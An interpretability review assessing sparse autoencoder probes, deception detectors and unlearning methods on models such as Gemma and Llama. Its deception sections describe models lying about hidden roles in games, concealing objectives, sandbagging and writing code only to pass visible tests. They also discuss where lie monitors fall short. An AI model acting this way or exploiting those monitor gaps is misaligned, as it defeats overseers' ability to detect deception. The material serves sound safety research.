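*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether a text contains the phrase "living room". The main experiments used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and the original Gemma Scope SAEs.

To build an SAE probe, the researchers took the latents' activations at the last token of each text. They selected latents, usually 16 or 128, the same way SAEBench's sparse probing task does, and trained a logistic regression on their activations. The five baselines used the raw activation at the same token. They were logistic regression, regression on the activation's principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

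Someone who tries dozens of SAEs and reports whichever does best on the test set will make SAEs look better than they are. The researchers avoided this with a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows", which measures what a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available:

1. For each task, tune all five baselines and measure their AUC on validation examples, which are separate from the test set.
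2. Pick the baseline with the highest validation AUC and record its AUC on the test set.
3. Add the SAE probes to the candidates, pick again by validation AUC, and record the new choice's test AUC.
4. Subtract the first test AUC from the second, and average the difference over all tasks.

The difference can be negative because the practitioner chooses a probe by its validation score. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.91 on validation and 0.90 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.92 and 0.88. The practitioner switches to the SAE probe and loses 0.02 on the test. Adding several SAE probes makes this more likely, because one of them may do well on validation by luck. But SAE probes also did worse on average when the researchers compared test scores directly, so choosing by validation score does not explain the result.

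With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. The researchers then tried four harder conditions:

- **Scarce data:** they trained on as few as two examples.
- **Class imbalance:** positive examples made up between 5% and 95% of the data.
- **Label noise:** they flipped up to half of the training labels.
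- **Covariate shift:** on eight tasks, the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance because they were in another language.

With scarce or imbalanced data, adding SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain at any setting, although the procedure chose them on up to 40 tasks. Validation scores are a poor guide to test scores under label noise and covariate shift, so for these conditions the researchers compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression. The SAE probe had no advantage under label noise and often did worse under covariate shift. The researchers repeated every condition except covariate shift on Llama-3.1-8B and found similar results.

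The researchers used layer 20 for every task because the baselines did best there, a choice that may have favoured the baselines. Some concepts might occupy a few latents at another layer but be spread over many at layer 20, and a probe limited to 16 latents can't combine as many weak signals as a dense probe can. Nobody has shown that using other layers would change the overall result.

### Higher L0 helped, but newer designs did not

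To decide which SAEs to use, Kantamneni and colleagues first trained probes on every Gemma Scope SAE for that layer. SAEs with higher L0 gave better probes. Width hardly mattered, though narrower dictionaries did very slightly better. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, saw something similar with spam detectors. An SAE with 262,000 latents and an L0 of 259 did worse than one with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 408, though this comparison can't separate the effect of width from that of L0.

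Chanin and Garriga-Alonso likewise found that a low L0 hurt *k*-sparse probes. One possible reason is that an SAE with a low L0 discards weak signals that a probe could have combined.

Raising L0 also improves reconstruction, so in this case higher explained variance is associated with better probes. The relationship weakens when the improvement comes from a new design. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, using SAEs that the SAEBench team had trained on Gemma-2-2B. They scored each design by its best average AUC across L0 values. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant, even though several had been built to improve reconstruction at a given L0.

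Probes can improve even while reconstruction gets worse. Delisle and Tan cite a 2025 result by Saraswatula and Klindt on whitening, which rescales activations so that they vary equally in every direction. Whitening improved sparse probing for both ReLU and TopK SAEs but made their reconstructions less accurate. A plausible reason is that ordinary training gives little weight to a concept whose direction accounts for little of the variance, even if a user wants to detect it.

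The reconstruction error can also contain much of the information that a classifier needs. For *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. In one experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, a classifier that used only the SAE's reconstruction error did about as well as one that used the latents. They did not investigate further, but suspected that shrinkage had left a trace of each latent in the error.

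### Good descriptions and good classifiers

A latent can have an accurate description and still fail on new data. For the "living room" task, the best latent in one Gemma Scope SAE had a description about living rooms and parlours and classified English texts almost perfectly. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test texts into French, the latent's AUC fell to 0.64. They then had a language model translate "living room" into 15 languages, and the latent fired most strongly on the English phrase and not at all on the French one.

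The table shows four of the eight latents that the researchers examined for this task:

| What the description says the latent fires on | AUC, English | AUC, French |
|---|---|---|
| Living rooms and parlours | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Locations, especially indoor spaces | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Technical terms in computing and engineering | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Materials and equipment for laboratory experiments | 0.73 | 0.65 |

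The laboratory latent did best in French, although its description has nothing to do with the task. The researchers suspect that the description is poor or that the French test set is unusual. They also had OpenAI's o1 model rank latents by their descriptions, then dropped the low-ranked ones to try to improve SAE probes on three shifted tasks. This raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the probes had lost under the shift. The probes therefore did worse under the shift mainly because the relevant latents did not generalise, rather than because of irrelevant ones.

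A latent can also classify well even when its description is bad. One latent recognised places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automated description was about the names of researchers and scientific authors. Anyone searching the dictionary's descriptions for places in Italy would have missed it.

### Detecting harmful intent

Google DeepMind's interpretability team chose a task closer to real monitoring. In research notes from March 2025, Smith and colleagues describe training probes to recognise prompts in which the user wants to do harm, including when a jailbreak disguises the request. They expected SAE probes to perform worse than dense probes on familiar data but thought the SAE probes might do better on new kinds of prompts.

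The training set combined harmful requests with ordinary instructions. The team wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, such as a role-play scenario. It also made some requests harmless without changing their wording, for instance by asking the model only to count the words. The shifted test set used different prompt sources, two new jailbreaks and two new harmless wrappers, such as asking for synonyms. The training set had 4,046 examples and the shifted test set had 3,850.

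Dense probes on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B were nearly perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and about 0.999 on the shifted set. Probes with a single latent could not fit the training set. SAE probes with about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar data but clearly worse on the shifted set, the opposite of what the team had hoped for.

The team wondered whether the SAEs themselves were the problem. Google had trained Gemma Scope's SAEs for the chat model on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's own replies. Finetuning them on real chat data closed only about half of the gap to dense probes, and training new SAEs entirely on chat data did about as well. In one variant, the team reset some of the latents at random before finetuning. This seemed to lower the frequency-weighted autointerp score, perhaps because the new latents had little time to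 train, but it still gave better probes than the original SAEs.

The team also trained dense probes on the SAEs' reconstructions to see whether the reconstructions had lost information. The table shows how far their AUROC fell below that of probes on the original activations:

| SAE | Training data | Familiar test data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
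| Finetuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On familiar data, the reconstructions were almost as good as the original activations. On shifted data, the original SAE's loss was about 27 times as large. A probe on its reconstructions would rank about 5% of pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in the wrong order, compared with about 0.1% for a probe on the activations. Testing the reconstructions only on familiar prompts would have missed most of this loss.

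### Why Google DeepMind's team changed direction

Smith and colleagues announced that they were giving fundamental SAE research lower priority. They found the probing results disheartening but would not have changed direction for that reason alone. Other groups had reported negative results on probing, unlearning and steering around the same time, and most of the clear wins over good baselines came from narrow or contrived tasks. The team argued that compelling wins should have been easier to find if SAEs were a big step forward.

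The Google DeepMind researchers still found SAEs useful for finding and removing misleading patterns in their training data, which probably helped the dense probes too. They recommended that future work spend much less effort on improving reconstruction at a given sparsity and more on understanding why SAEs fall short on practical tasks. Nine months later, Google DeepMind still released the much larger Gemma Scope 2 collection.

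The team was also unsure whether an ideal SAE would beat a dense probe here. Its original argument depended on harmful intent being a simple combination of a few concepts, each with its own latent or small group of latents. But harmful intent may be a loose category that depends on the judgement of whoever labelled the data. The SAE might also lack some of the relevant concepts, or have equally good latents for misleading patterns, in which case a sparse probe would be no more likely to use the right ones.

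An invented example shows how a perfect dictionary could lose. Suppose a model represents requests about poison, fraud and hacking with the directions

$$0.6h + 0.8p, \qquad 0.6h + 0.8q, \qquad 0.6h + 0.8r$$

where $h$ is a component that all three share and $h$, $p$, $q$ and $r$ are perpendicular. An ideal SAE might have one latent for each kind of request. A sparse probe trained on poison and fraud would select those two latents and give hacking a score of zero. A dense probe that averaged the two training directions would point along $0.6h + 0.4p + 0.4q$. Its score for hacking would be 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, which is still above zero, the score for an unrelated request. The dense probe generalises better because it uses what the harmful requests have in common.

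Nobody has shown that this happened in Gemma, but the possibility means that a poor SAE probe doesn't prove the dictionary is poor. A poor probe is still a problem for someone who wants to detect harmful intent, because they need a detector for the concept as people define it, whether or not the model represents it as a unit.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (March 2026) gives a rough idea of how much a better sparse code could improve classifiers. It replaced the SAE's encoder, which computes all the latents in one step, with a slower method that searches for the best sparse code for each input. On Gemma-2-2B, this method beat a TopK SAE on all eight datasets, by an average of 1.2 percentage points. It beat probes on the raw activations on six of the eight, but by an average of only 0.2 points. These tests used familiar data, where sparse codes were least likely to have an advantage.

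### Do sparse probes avoid misleading patterns?

Later tests give little support to the hope that sparse probes ignore misleading patterns. Fomin (*When Benchmarks Lie*, 2026) trained classifiers for malicious prompts on 18 datasets, holding out each dataset in turn for testing. On Llama-3.1-8B, a dense probe's AUC was 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation but 0.912 on the held-out datasets, so the near-perfect result in the Google DeepMind study does not hold for every distribution shift. The SAE probe scored only 0.838 there. It used an earlier layer than the dense probe, but dense probes did about equally well at both layers, so the difference in layer probably doesn't explain the gap.

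Fomin then measured how much each latent's weight in the classifier depended on any one dataset:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the latent's weight when the classifier trains on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight when dataset $i$ is left out. If a latent's weight is 2.0 with all the datasets but drops to 0.2 without one dataset of emails, $r_j$ is 0.1. The latent probably helped the classifier recognise that dataset rather than malicious prompts in general. Between 28% and 44% of the top latents, depending on the model, were such shortcuts. A classifier could also identify which dataset a prompt came from more accurately with SAE latents (96.6%) than with raw activations (89%).

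Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, found SAE latents and dense probes more evenly matched. They looked for latents in Gemma 2 that show whether a question is answerable from the information given. On the original dataset, the best single latents reached an accuracy of about 0.8, compared with 0.9 for dense probes. On other datasets, from yes-or-no questions to equations with missing variables, both methods were inconsistent. The SAE contained good latents for some of these datasets, but they were not the ones the researchers had found on the original data. Combining more latents improved accuracy on the original data but did not beat the best single latent on the other datasets. An SAE can therefore contain a useful latent that the usual selection method misses, and no summary statistic for the whole SAE would reveal this.

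### When SAE probes win

SAE probes do better when the evidence is scattered through a long text. A prompt may mention a pathogen once and then continue for several paragraphs, so the activations at the last token may contain little information about it. Max-pooling instead takes each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. On prompts written by a language model, SAE classifiers with max-pooling matched or slightly beat classifiers that used raw activations in Anthropic's 2024 study. On prompts that the researchers had translated into other languages or encoded, the SAE classifier had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. On prompts written by people, raw activations did slightly better.

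Bricken and colleagues also found that adding biology text to the SAE's training data improved their classifiers, except on the human-written prompts. They needed to format conversations the same way when training the language model, the SAE and the classifier. A user could not tell from the usual summary statistics whether a downloaded SAE meets either condition.

Max-pooling can make the baseline look too weak, however. It works poorly on raw activations because a single entry usually has no clear meaning. A better baseline is an attention probe, which learns which tokens to use:

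$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot x_s}}$$

An attention probe uses a learned vector $q$ to set the weight $a_t$ on each token's activation $x_t$, and uses $v$ to classify. In Kantamneni et al., SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. With max-pooling, they beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, but this fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use attention probes. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns against attributing every disagreement between studies to pooling, since the studies also differ in their classifiers, selected latents and baselines.

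*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, OpenAI, 2025) tested an SAE with about 512,000 latents on GPT-4o. Max-pooled SAE probes generally beat last-token probes on raw activations at detecting harassment, violence and false answers. They did worse on film-review sentiment when training data were scarce, probably because the last token already summarises the sentiment. The study had no attention-probe baseline.

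A third method did better still with little data. The researchers added a question to the end of the text, such as whether it contained violence, and then trained a dense probe on the last token. This method needed fewer labelled examples than the SAE probe and generalised better, but the model has to process extra text for every check. SAE probes generalised worse than ordinary last-token probes in two of four tests, including one that went from English to other languages. They had done better on Anthropic's translated prompts, so their advantage across languages is not reliable. Tillman and Mossing recommend SAE probes mainly when there is plenty of labelled data and no spare computing power for extra prompts.

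The strongest case for SAE probes comes from Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025). Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to remove names, addresses and other personal data from messages to its AI agents. For privacy reasons, the developers could train only on synthetic messages, but the detector had to work on real ones. SAE probes on Llama 3.1 8B found more of the personal data in real messages than dense probes or attention probes did, and Rakuten deployed them. The SAE probes were also more robust when the developers deliberately mislabelled some of the training data.

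Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in this result, but it did test strong baselines. It reports that a smaller language model, finetuned for the task, matched the SAE probes at finding the exact boundaries of each item and beat them when partial matches counted. The SAE probes' advantage over dense probes also disappeared on English-only data. The main practical attraction of SAE probes is that a company can add more detectors to the same SAE at little extra cost, without retraining a language model each time.

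Goodfire suggests several reasons why its results differ from earlier ones. The shift from synthetic to real messages may have been unusually large, much of the text was in Japanese, and the probes had to label individual tokens instead of whole prompts. The SAE was also fairly small, with 32,768 latents. Goodfire expects wider SAEs to split concepts into more latents and to generalise worse from small training sets. It did not test SAEs of different widths on the real messages, so we don't know how much width contributed to this success.

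## Can SAE features detect deception?

Some SAE latents separate deceptive from honest behaviour in particular tests, but none of the studies below shows them detecting lies more reliably than probes on raw activations do. Choosing latents because their descriptions mention deception has worked especially badly. None of the studies compared SAEs of different L0, width or fidelity on the same lies, so they can't show which of these statistics predicts better detection.

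### What counts as catching a lie?

Deception is harder to label than harmful intent, because the label depends on what the model represents as true. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, are mainly concerned with strategic deception, in which an AI system tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. They describe three ways in which an apparent example can fail:

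- A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned a reflex, with no aim of misleading anyone.
- A model asked to play a dishonest character may only be following instructions.
- A prompt can change what the model represents as true, so an answer that contradicts its earlier ones may still be honest.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, chose a narrower target, the "knowing falsehood", which is a statement that the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose. They attribute a belief to a model if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model gives that answer once nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie, or if the model could only have done well in training by learning it. By this standard, a detector should behave as follows:

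| The model's output | Is it about deception? | Should the detector fire? |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate summary of a fraud trial | Yes | No |
| "I am a Liberal", when the model's secret role in a game is Fascist | No | Yes |
| "I am a Liberal", when that is the model's role | No | No |
| A wrong date that the model represents as correct | No | No |

A latent that responds to talk of deception would misclassify the first two rows. The middle two rows contain the same words, so a detector has to use something other than the wording of the reply to tell them apart.

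Dense probes are now a strong baseline for detecting deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained theirs on 163,016 transcripts covering many kinds of falsehood. In 14 scenarios where an agent secretly pursued a side task, their best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. They also compared two models that denied having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely. A probe distinguished the two models' activations on identical transcripts with an AUC of 99.5%.

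A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many lies if it must rarely raise false alarms. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a linear probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. The probe used one model's activations as that model processed another model's transcripts, so it could detect only what the transcripts revealed.

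### Latents with "deception" in their labels

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents labelled as deception respond when a model lies. They gave models a transcript of a political game in which the model is secretly the Fascist leader and other players demand to know its party. All 38 models lied at least once, though some played only a few times. The prompt told the models to play "ruthlessly to win", so role-play may explain much of the lying.

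For Gemma 2, the researchers looked at a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents. The latents labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not activate in most of the deceptive examples, and neither did those for falsehoods in political speech and misinformation in the news. Only a latent for secrecy in interactions activated reliably.

They also turned more than 100 hand-picked latents up or down in Llama 3.3 70B, using an SAE from Goodfire. Suppressing any one deception latent did not stop the model from lying about its role, whereas suppressing a latent for bananas stopped it from mentioning bananas. Suppressing three latents at once occasionally prevented the lie but made the text much less coherent.

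The study is small and has no dense probe for comparison, so we don't know whether a probe would have detected the same lies. It also lacks matched games in which the model's honest answer would be "Liberal", which are needed to measure false alarms. It is still a useful warning against searching a dictionary for "deception" and treating the features that turn up as lie detectors.

A good autointerp score would not have prevented this failure. Suppose an evaluator tests the description "deception and betrayal" on 200 passages of ordinary text. The latent fires on 100 of them, mostly crime fiction and reports of fraud, and a judge using the description correctly predicts whether it fires for 95% of the 200. None of the passages is a lie told by the model, so the score would be 0.95 whether the latent fired on all of the model's lies or on none. Sensitivity tests would not measure this either,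 because their new passages would be more crime fiction.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, selected latents by their behaviour instead. They used questions that Llama 3.3 70B had to answer while pretending to be honest or dishonest, and picked the latents in Goodfire's SAE that differed most between the two conditions. They then tested ten of these latents on a text version of the game Among Us, in which impostors secretly kill crewmates and try to avoid being voted out. The table shows how well five of them separated impostors from crewmates:

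| What the description says the latent is about | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The assistant promoting and embodying honesty | 0.967 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation or fraud | 0.675 |
| The assistant being open about its limitations | 0.500 |
| Contexts involving deception or lying | 0.182 |

The best latent did very well, but the average AUROC for all ten was only 0.58. Four scored exactly 0.500, as a latent that never fires would. These differences are hard to predict from the latents' descriptions. Someone relying on them might well have chosen the latent for contexts involving deception or lying, which activated less for impostors than for crewmates. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that it responds to analysing deception rather than practising it. That would fit this game, because crewmates spend their meetings working out who is lying. Reversing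 the latent's score would give an AUROC of 0.818, but a user would need labelled examples of lying to know to reverse it.

Even the 0.967 figure doesn't quite measure lie detection, because the labels record each player's role, and impostors sometimes tell the truth to gain trust. The researchers acknowledge that their detectors might partly respond to words associated with the role. Their dense probes, which reached AUCs of 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception, ran on a different model, Phi-4, so the study doesn't show whether dense probes or latents work better.

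Choosing latents by behaviour can also select ones that respond to habits of phrasing. The post *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* examined a model trained to hide an objective. Two of the latents most associated with concealment seemed to fire on stock phrases, such as praise for the user's question.

### Probes on SAE features and on raw activations

A fairer test of the SAE is to train a probe on all its latents, so the result doesn't depend on which latent someone chose. The usual reference point for dense probes is Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. One of its methods adds the question "Was your last response deceptive?" after the model's reply, fills in the answer "No", and applies a probe to the activations there. This method separated deceptive from control responses almost perfectly.

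Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared dense and SAE probes directly, using layer 31 of Gemma-2-27B and a Gemma Scope SAE with 131,072 latents. The training data included 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They tested the probes on four other kinds of lie:

- a false claim about what the model is, such as claiming to be human
- a denial that it knows the user's gender, which it has learned but must keep secret
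- a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question about biosecurity or cybersecurity, in a harmful context
- a denial that it knows how to do something hazardous

The table gives the AUROC of logistic regression trained on the original data. It also gives a ceiling from a probe trained on half of each test dataset, using activations after a follow-up question, and tested on the other half.

| Kind of lie | Dense | SAE | Dense ceiling | SAE ceiling |
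|---|---|---|---|---|
| False identity | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The SAE gave no overall gain. However, the logistic regression scores are a weak test of the SAE because most are near or below chance for both representations. Probes trained on one set of lies mostly failed to transfer to the others. The ceilings are more informative and show that the SAE's latents kept nearly all the information about lying that a probe could use.

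Moustafa and colleagues report an exception in the two harmful settings, where SAE features improved some probes, but their results give this claim little support. No probe's AUROC rose by more than 0.01 in those settings. Recall rose more in a few cases, such as from 0.20 to 0.36 for a probe that used pairs of features to detect denials of hazardous knowledge. But that probe's AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.48, so it caught more lies by flagging more replies overall, without getting better at telling lies from honest replies. The largest AUROC gain was outside the harmful settings, on false identity, where a simple probe based on the difference between class averages rose from 0.53 to 0.63.

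The follow-up question did not solve the transfer problem either. On another model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, follow-up probes scored between 0.12 and 0.55 on these lies. This shows how much the method depends on the training examples, but it doesn't contradict the original result, because these probes were trained on different data from Apollo's.

Descriptions may be more useful for choosing which directions a probe can use. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on role-play deception and tested them on three of Apollo's other datasets. They used principal components of Llama-3.1-8B's activations instead of SAE latents. A language model described each of the top 100 components based on the training replies that scored highest and lowest on it, and a judge picked 19 that seemed likely to reflect deception in general.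 Limiting the probe to those 19 raised its AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on false reports about insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. Limiting it to the 19 components with the most variance gave much worse results on both.

This result covers only one model and one training set, but it suggests why the labels in the Secret Agenda study failed. Yoo and Skapars based their descriptions on honest and deceptive replies, then used labelled examples to weight each component. The labels on a public SAE usually come from ordinary text, and a user who relies on them alone lacks the correction that labelled examples provide. The result also counts against using variance as a guide to usefulness, since the directions that helped were not the ones that explained most of the variance.

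### Can a detector work without finding the cause?

A probe can detect a signal that has little effect on what the model does. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they told to answer incorrectly when asked whether factual statements were true. They used an existing probe whose direction $w$ separates true statements from false ones, with an AUROC of 0.98 in this setting. They then ranked the 16,384 latents of a Gemma Scope SAE in two ways:

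$$\text{alignment}_i = |w \cdot d_i|, \qquad \text{sensitivity}_i = \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial\,(\text{logit}_{\text{True}} - \text{logit}_{\text{False}})}{\partial f_i}\right|$$

Alignment measures how much the probe's score changes when latent $i$ becomes more active, and sensitivity measures how much the model's preference for answering "True" changes. Only 12 latents ranked in the top 100 on both.

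Ablation confirmed that the rankings measure different things. Removing 16 latents that ranked highly on both measures changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it on 27%. Removing latents that ranked highly only on alignment changed about 6% of answers, compared with 1% for random latents. But removing these alignment-only latents changed the probe's score about five times as much as removing the shared ones.

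Alignment with $w$ doesn't account for how strongly a latent fires. When the researchers chose 16 latents by their contribution to the probe's score, which depends on both alignment and firing strength, ablating them changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 18.1% for removing the probe's whole direction. The probe did contain information about what drives the model's answers, but selecting the latents most aligned with $w$ was a poor way to find it.

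A probe can still work as a monitor, because it only needs a signal that reliably accompanies lying, even if that signal doesn't cause the lie. But a developer shouldn't expect to stop the lying by suppressing the latents the monitor depends on. Suppressing even the latents that did affect answers didn't make the model honest. In a test on 800 statements, ablating 16 of these latents changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. A signal with little effect on behaviour could also disappear after further training while the lying continues, so a developer should test the monitor again whenever the model changes.

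### Which SAE would detect lies best?

These studies cannot answer that question because none of them compared SAEs from the same language model. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, Moustafa and colleagues, and Tillman and Mossing each used one SAE. DeLeeuw and colleagues used three and Tiwari and colleagues used two, but each SAE belonged to a different model, so any difference in results could come from the model. The false answers in Tillman and Mossing's study were also consistent errors on hard factual questions, which need not be lies.

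Tiwari and colleagues do provide a more direct check than the usual statistics. An activation is the sum of the SAE's reconstruction and its error, so a linear probe's score splits the same way:

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

They applied this to a probe on Qwen3-8B that distinguishes correct code from code written only to pass the visible tests. The probe's margin between the two was 3.84 on the raw activations. The reconstruction supplied 1.00 of this and the error 2.84, so the SAE kept only 26% of the signal. Ablating latents aligned with the probe changed about a third of its predictions on the reconstruction but almost none on the raw activations.

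Explained variance can't show whether an SAE has lost information in one particular direction. Researchers could take the Gemma Scope SAEs for a single layer and measure what share of a deception probe's margin each one preserves. They could then test whether that share, L0 or explained variance best predicts how well each SAE's latents detect new kinds of lie.

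## What decides whether SAE-based unlearning works?

In experiments so far, the success of SAE-based unlearning has depended more on the rule for when to intervene than on the choice of SAE. Unlearning means lowering a model's performance on a hazardous subject while preserving its other abilities.

Researchers usually test forgetting with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that stand in for hazardous knowledge. They usually check for damage to other knowledge with Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), which covers ordinary school and university subjects. Questions in both tests have four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Ideal unlearning would lower WMDP accuracy to about that level and leave MMLU accuracy unchanged.

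### Clamping latents below zero

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, measured how often each latent fires on text about the hazardous subject (the forget text) and on Wikipedia articles (the retain text). They discarded latents that fire on more than about 1% of the retain text, then kept the 10 to 50 that fire most often on the forget text. Whenever one of these latents fires, they clamp it to a fixed negative value, $-c$. For a single latent, this changes the activation to

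$$x' = x - (f_i + c)\,d_i \quad \text{when } f_i > 0$$

Zeroing the latent ($c = 0$) had no noticeable effect. In one example, the model still gave the right answer with over 99% probability after the researchers zeroed a relevant latent. It switched firmly to a wrong answer only when they clamped the latent to about −20. Clamping to a negative value does more than remove the latent's contribution. If a latent's value is 5, zeroing it moves the activation by 5 units, while clamping it to −20 moves the activation by 25.

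To test whether the direction of this push matters, random latents were clamped whenever the selected latents fired, in their place. On Gemma 2 2B, this caused much less forgetting and raised the loss more than the original method did. On the older Gemma 2B, it worked as well as the original method, so the selected latents may have served mainly to detect when to intervene on that model.

The main comparison was with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes the model so that its activations on forget text move in a random direction while those on retain text stay the same. Clamping many latents could lower WMDP accuracy about as far as RMU did, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy more. Clamping seemed to increase the model's loss on general text less than RMU did.

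Clamping does not require good reconstruction. Farrell and colleagues describe the method as adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the activation, which leaves the rest unchanged, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Their SAE could support unlearning even though replacing the activations with its full reconstruction raised the chat model's loss by 0.886, enough to cut the model's typical probability for the next token by more than half.

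### Better results from similar SAEs

Three papers in spring 2025 reported better results than Farrell and colleagues had. All three used public Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents on versions of Gemma 2 2B, as Farrell and colleagues had in their main comparison.

In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) raised the threshold at which a latent counts as firing, so that weak activations no longer trigger the clamp. In a second version, the chosen latents only trigger the clamp, which applies a strongly negative value to a single latent whose label mentions refusal. This version cut WMDP-Bio accuracy from 58.6% to 27.2%, compared with 31.5% for RMU. But it also cut accuracy on four MMLU subjects from 57.1% to 53.5%, while RMU did not lower it, so it is not clearly better. The choice of latent is also odd,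 because a strongly negative value should make the model refuse less if the label is right. The clamp may therefore work mainly by disrupting the activation.

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, introduced Dynamic SAE Guardrails, which look at the whole text before intervening. The method calculates the share of tokens on which at least one chosen latent fires:

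$$\rho(x) = \frac{\text{tokens on which a chosen latent fires}}{\text{all tokens in the text}}$$

If $\rho$ exceeds a threshold, the method clamps the chosen latents on every token; otherwise it changes nothing. Suppose a history question about a plague makes a biology latent fire on 3 of its 100 tokens. Farrell and colleagues' method would intervene on those three tokens, but a gate with a threshold of 20% would not intervene at all. Muhamed and colleagues set the threshold so that only 5% of retain texts exceed it. They also chose latents by the ratio of their mean squared activation on forget text to that on retain text, which accounts for how strongly each latent fires.

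They tested each method on questions that the original model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the options. The original model therefore scores 100%, and the figures below are not ordinary accuracies. The MMLU column comes from the biology test.

| Method | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamping without a gate | 59.22% | 52.73% | 99.03% |
| RMU | 50.00% | 88.00% | 99.47% |
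| Dynamic SAE Guardrails | 29.64% | 26.74% | 99.34% |

The main Guardrails experiment used an SAE for layer 3 with an L0 of 142, while Farrell and colleagues used one for the same layer with an L0 of about 59. Two further tests make it unlikely that L0 explains the improvement. When Muhamed and colleagues removed the gate and kept their way of choosing latents, strong clamping still caused forgetting but lowered MMLU accuracy. With the gate, MMLU accuracy stayed above 99%. They also applied the gate to an SAE with an L0 of 59, using 20 latents found by searching the public descriptions for "Biology" or "Cybersecurity". Gated clamping again beat RMU and ungated clamping, although the researchers picked the best of several thresholds.

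Descriptions of latents worked better here than for detecting deception. The gate only has to identify a text's topic, which these descriptions usually record.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, used the SAE to guide fine-tuning instead. They collected the directions of the latents most and least relevant to the forget text. Training pushes activations on forget text toward a random vector in the span of the least relevant directions, keeps activations on retain text near their original values, and penalises weight changes outside the span of the most relevant directions. The method resembles RMU with directions from an SAE, and the finished model does not need the SAE.

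On WMDP-Cyber, this method lowered accuracy from 37.6% to 23.9%, while RMU lowered it to 27.1%. Both results are close to guessing, so the gap is weak evidence about how much knowledge remains. The method's advantage on a school mathematics test may matter more, where accuracy fell from 43.8% to 42.1% with this method and to 39.8% with RMU.

Results varied this much with the same or similar SAEs, so L0, width and reconstruction cannot have decided the outcome in these studies. This doesn't show that any SAE would work, since all the SAEs came from one collection, and an SAE without usable latents for the subject would give the gate nothing to detect.

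### How SAEBench scores unlearning

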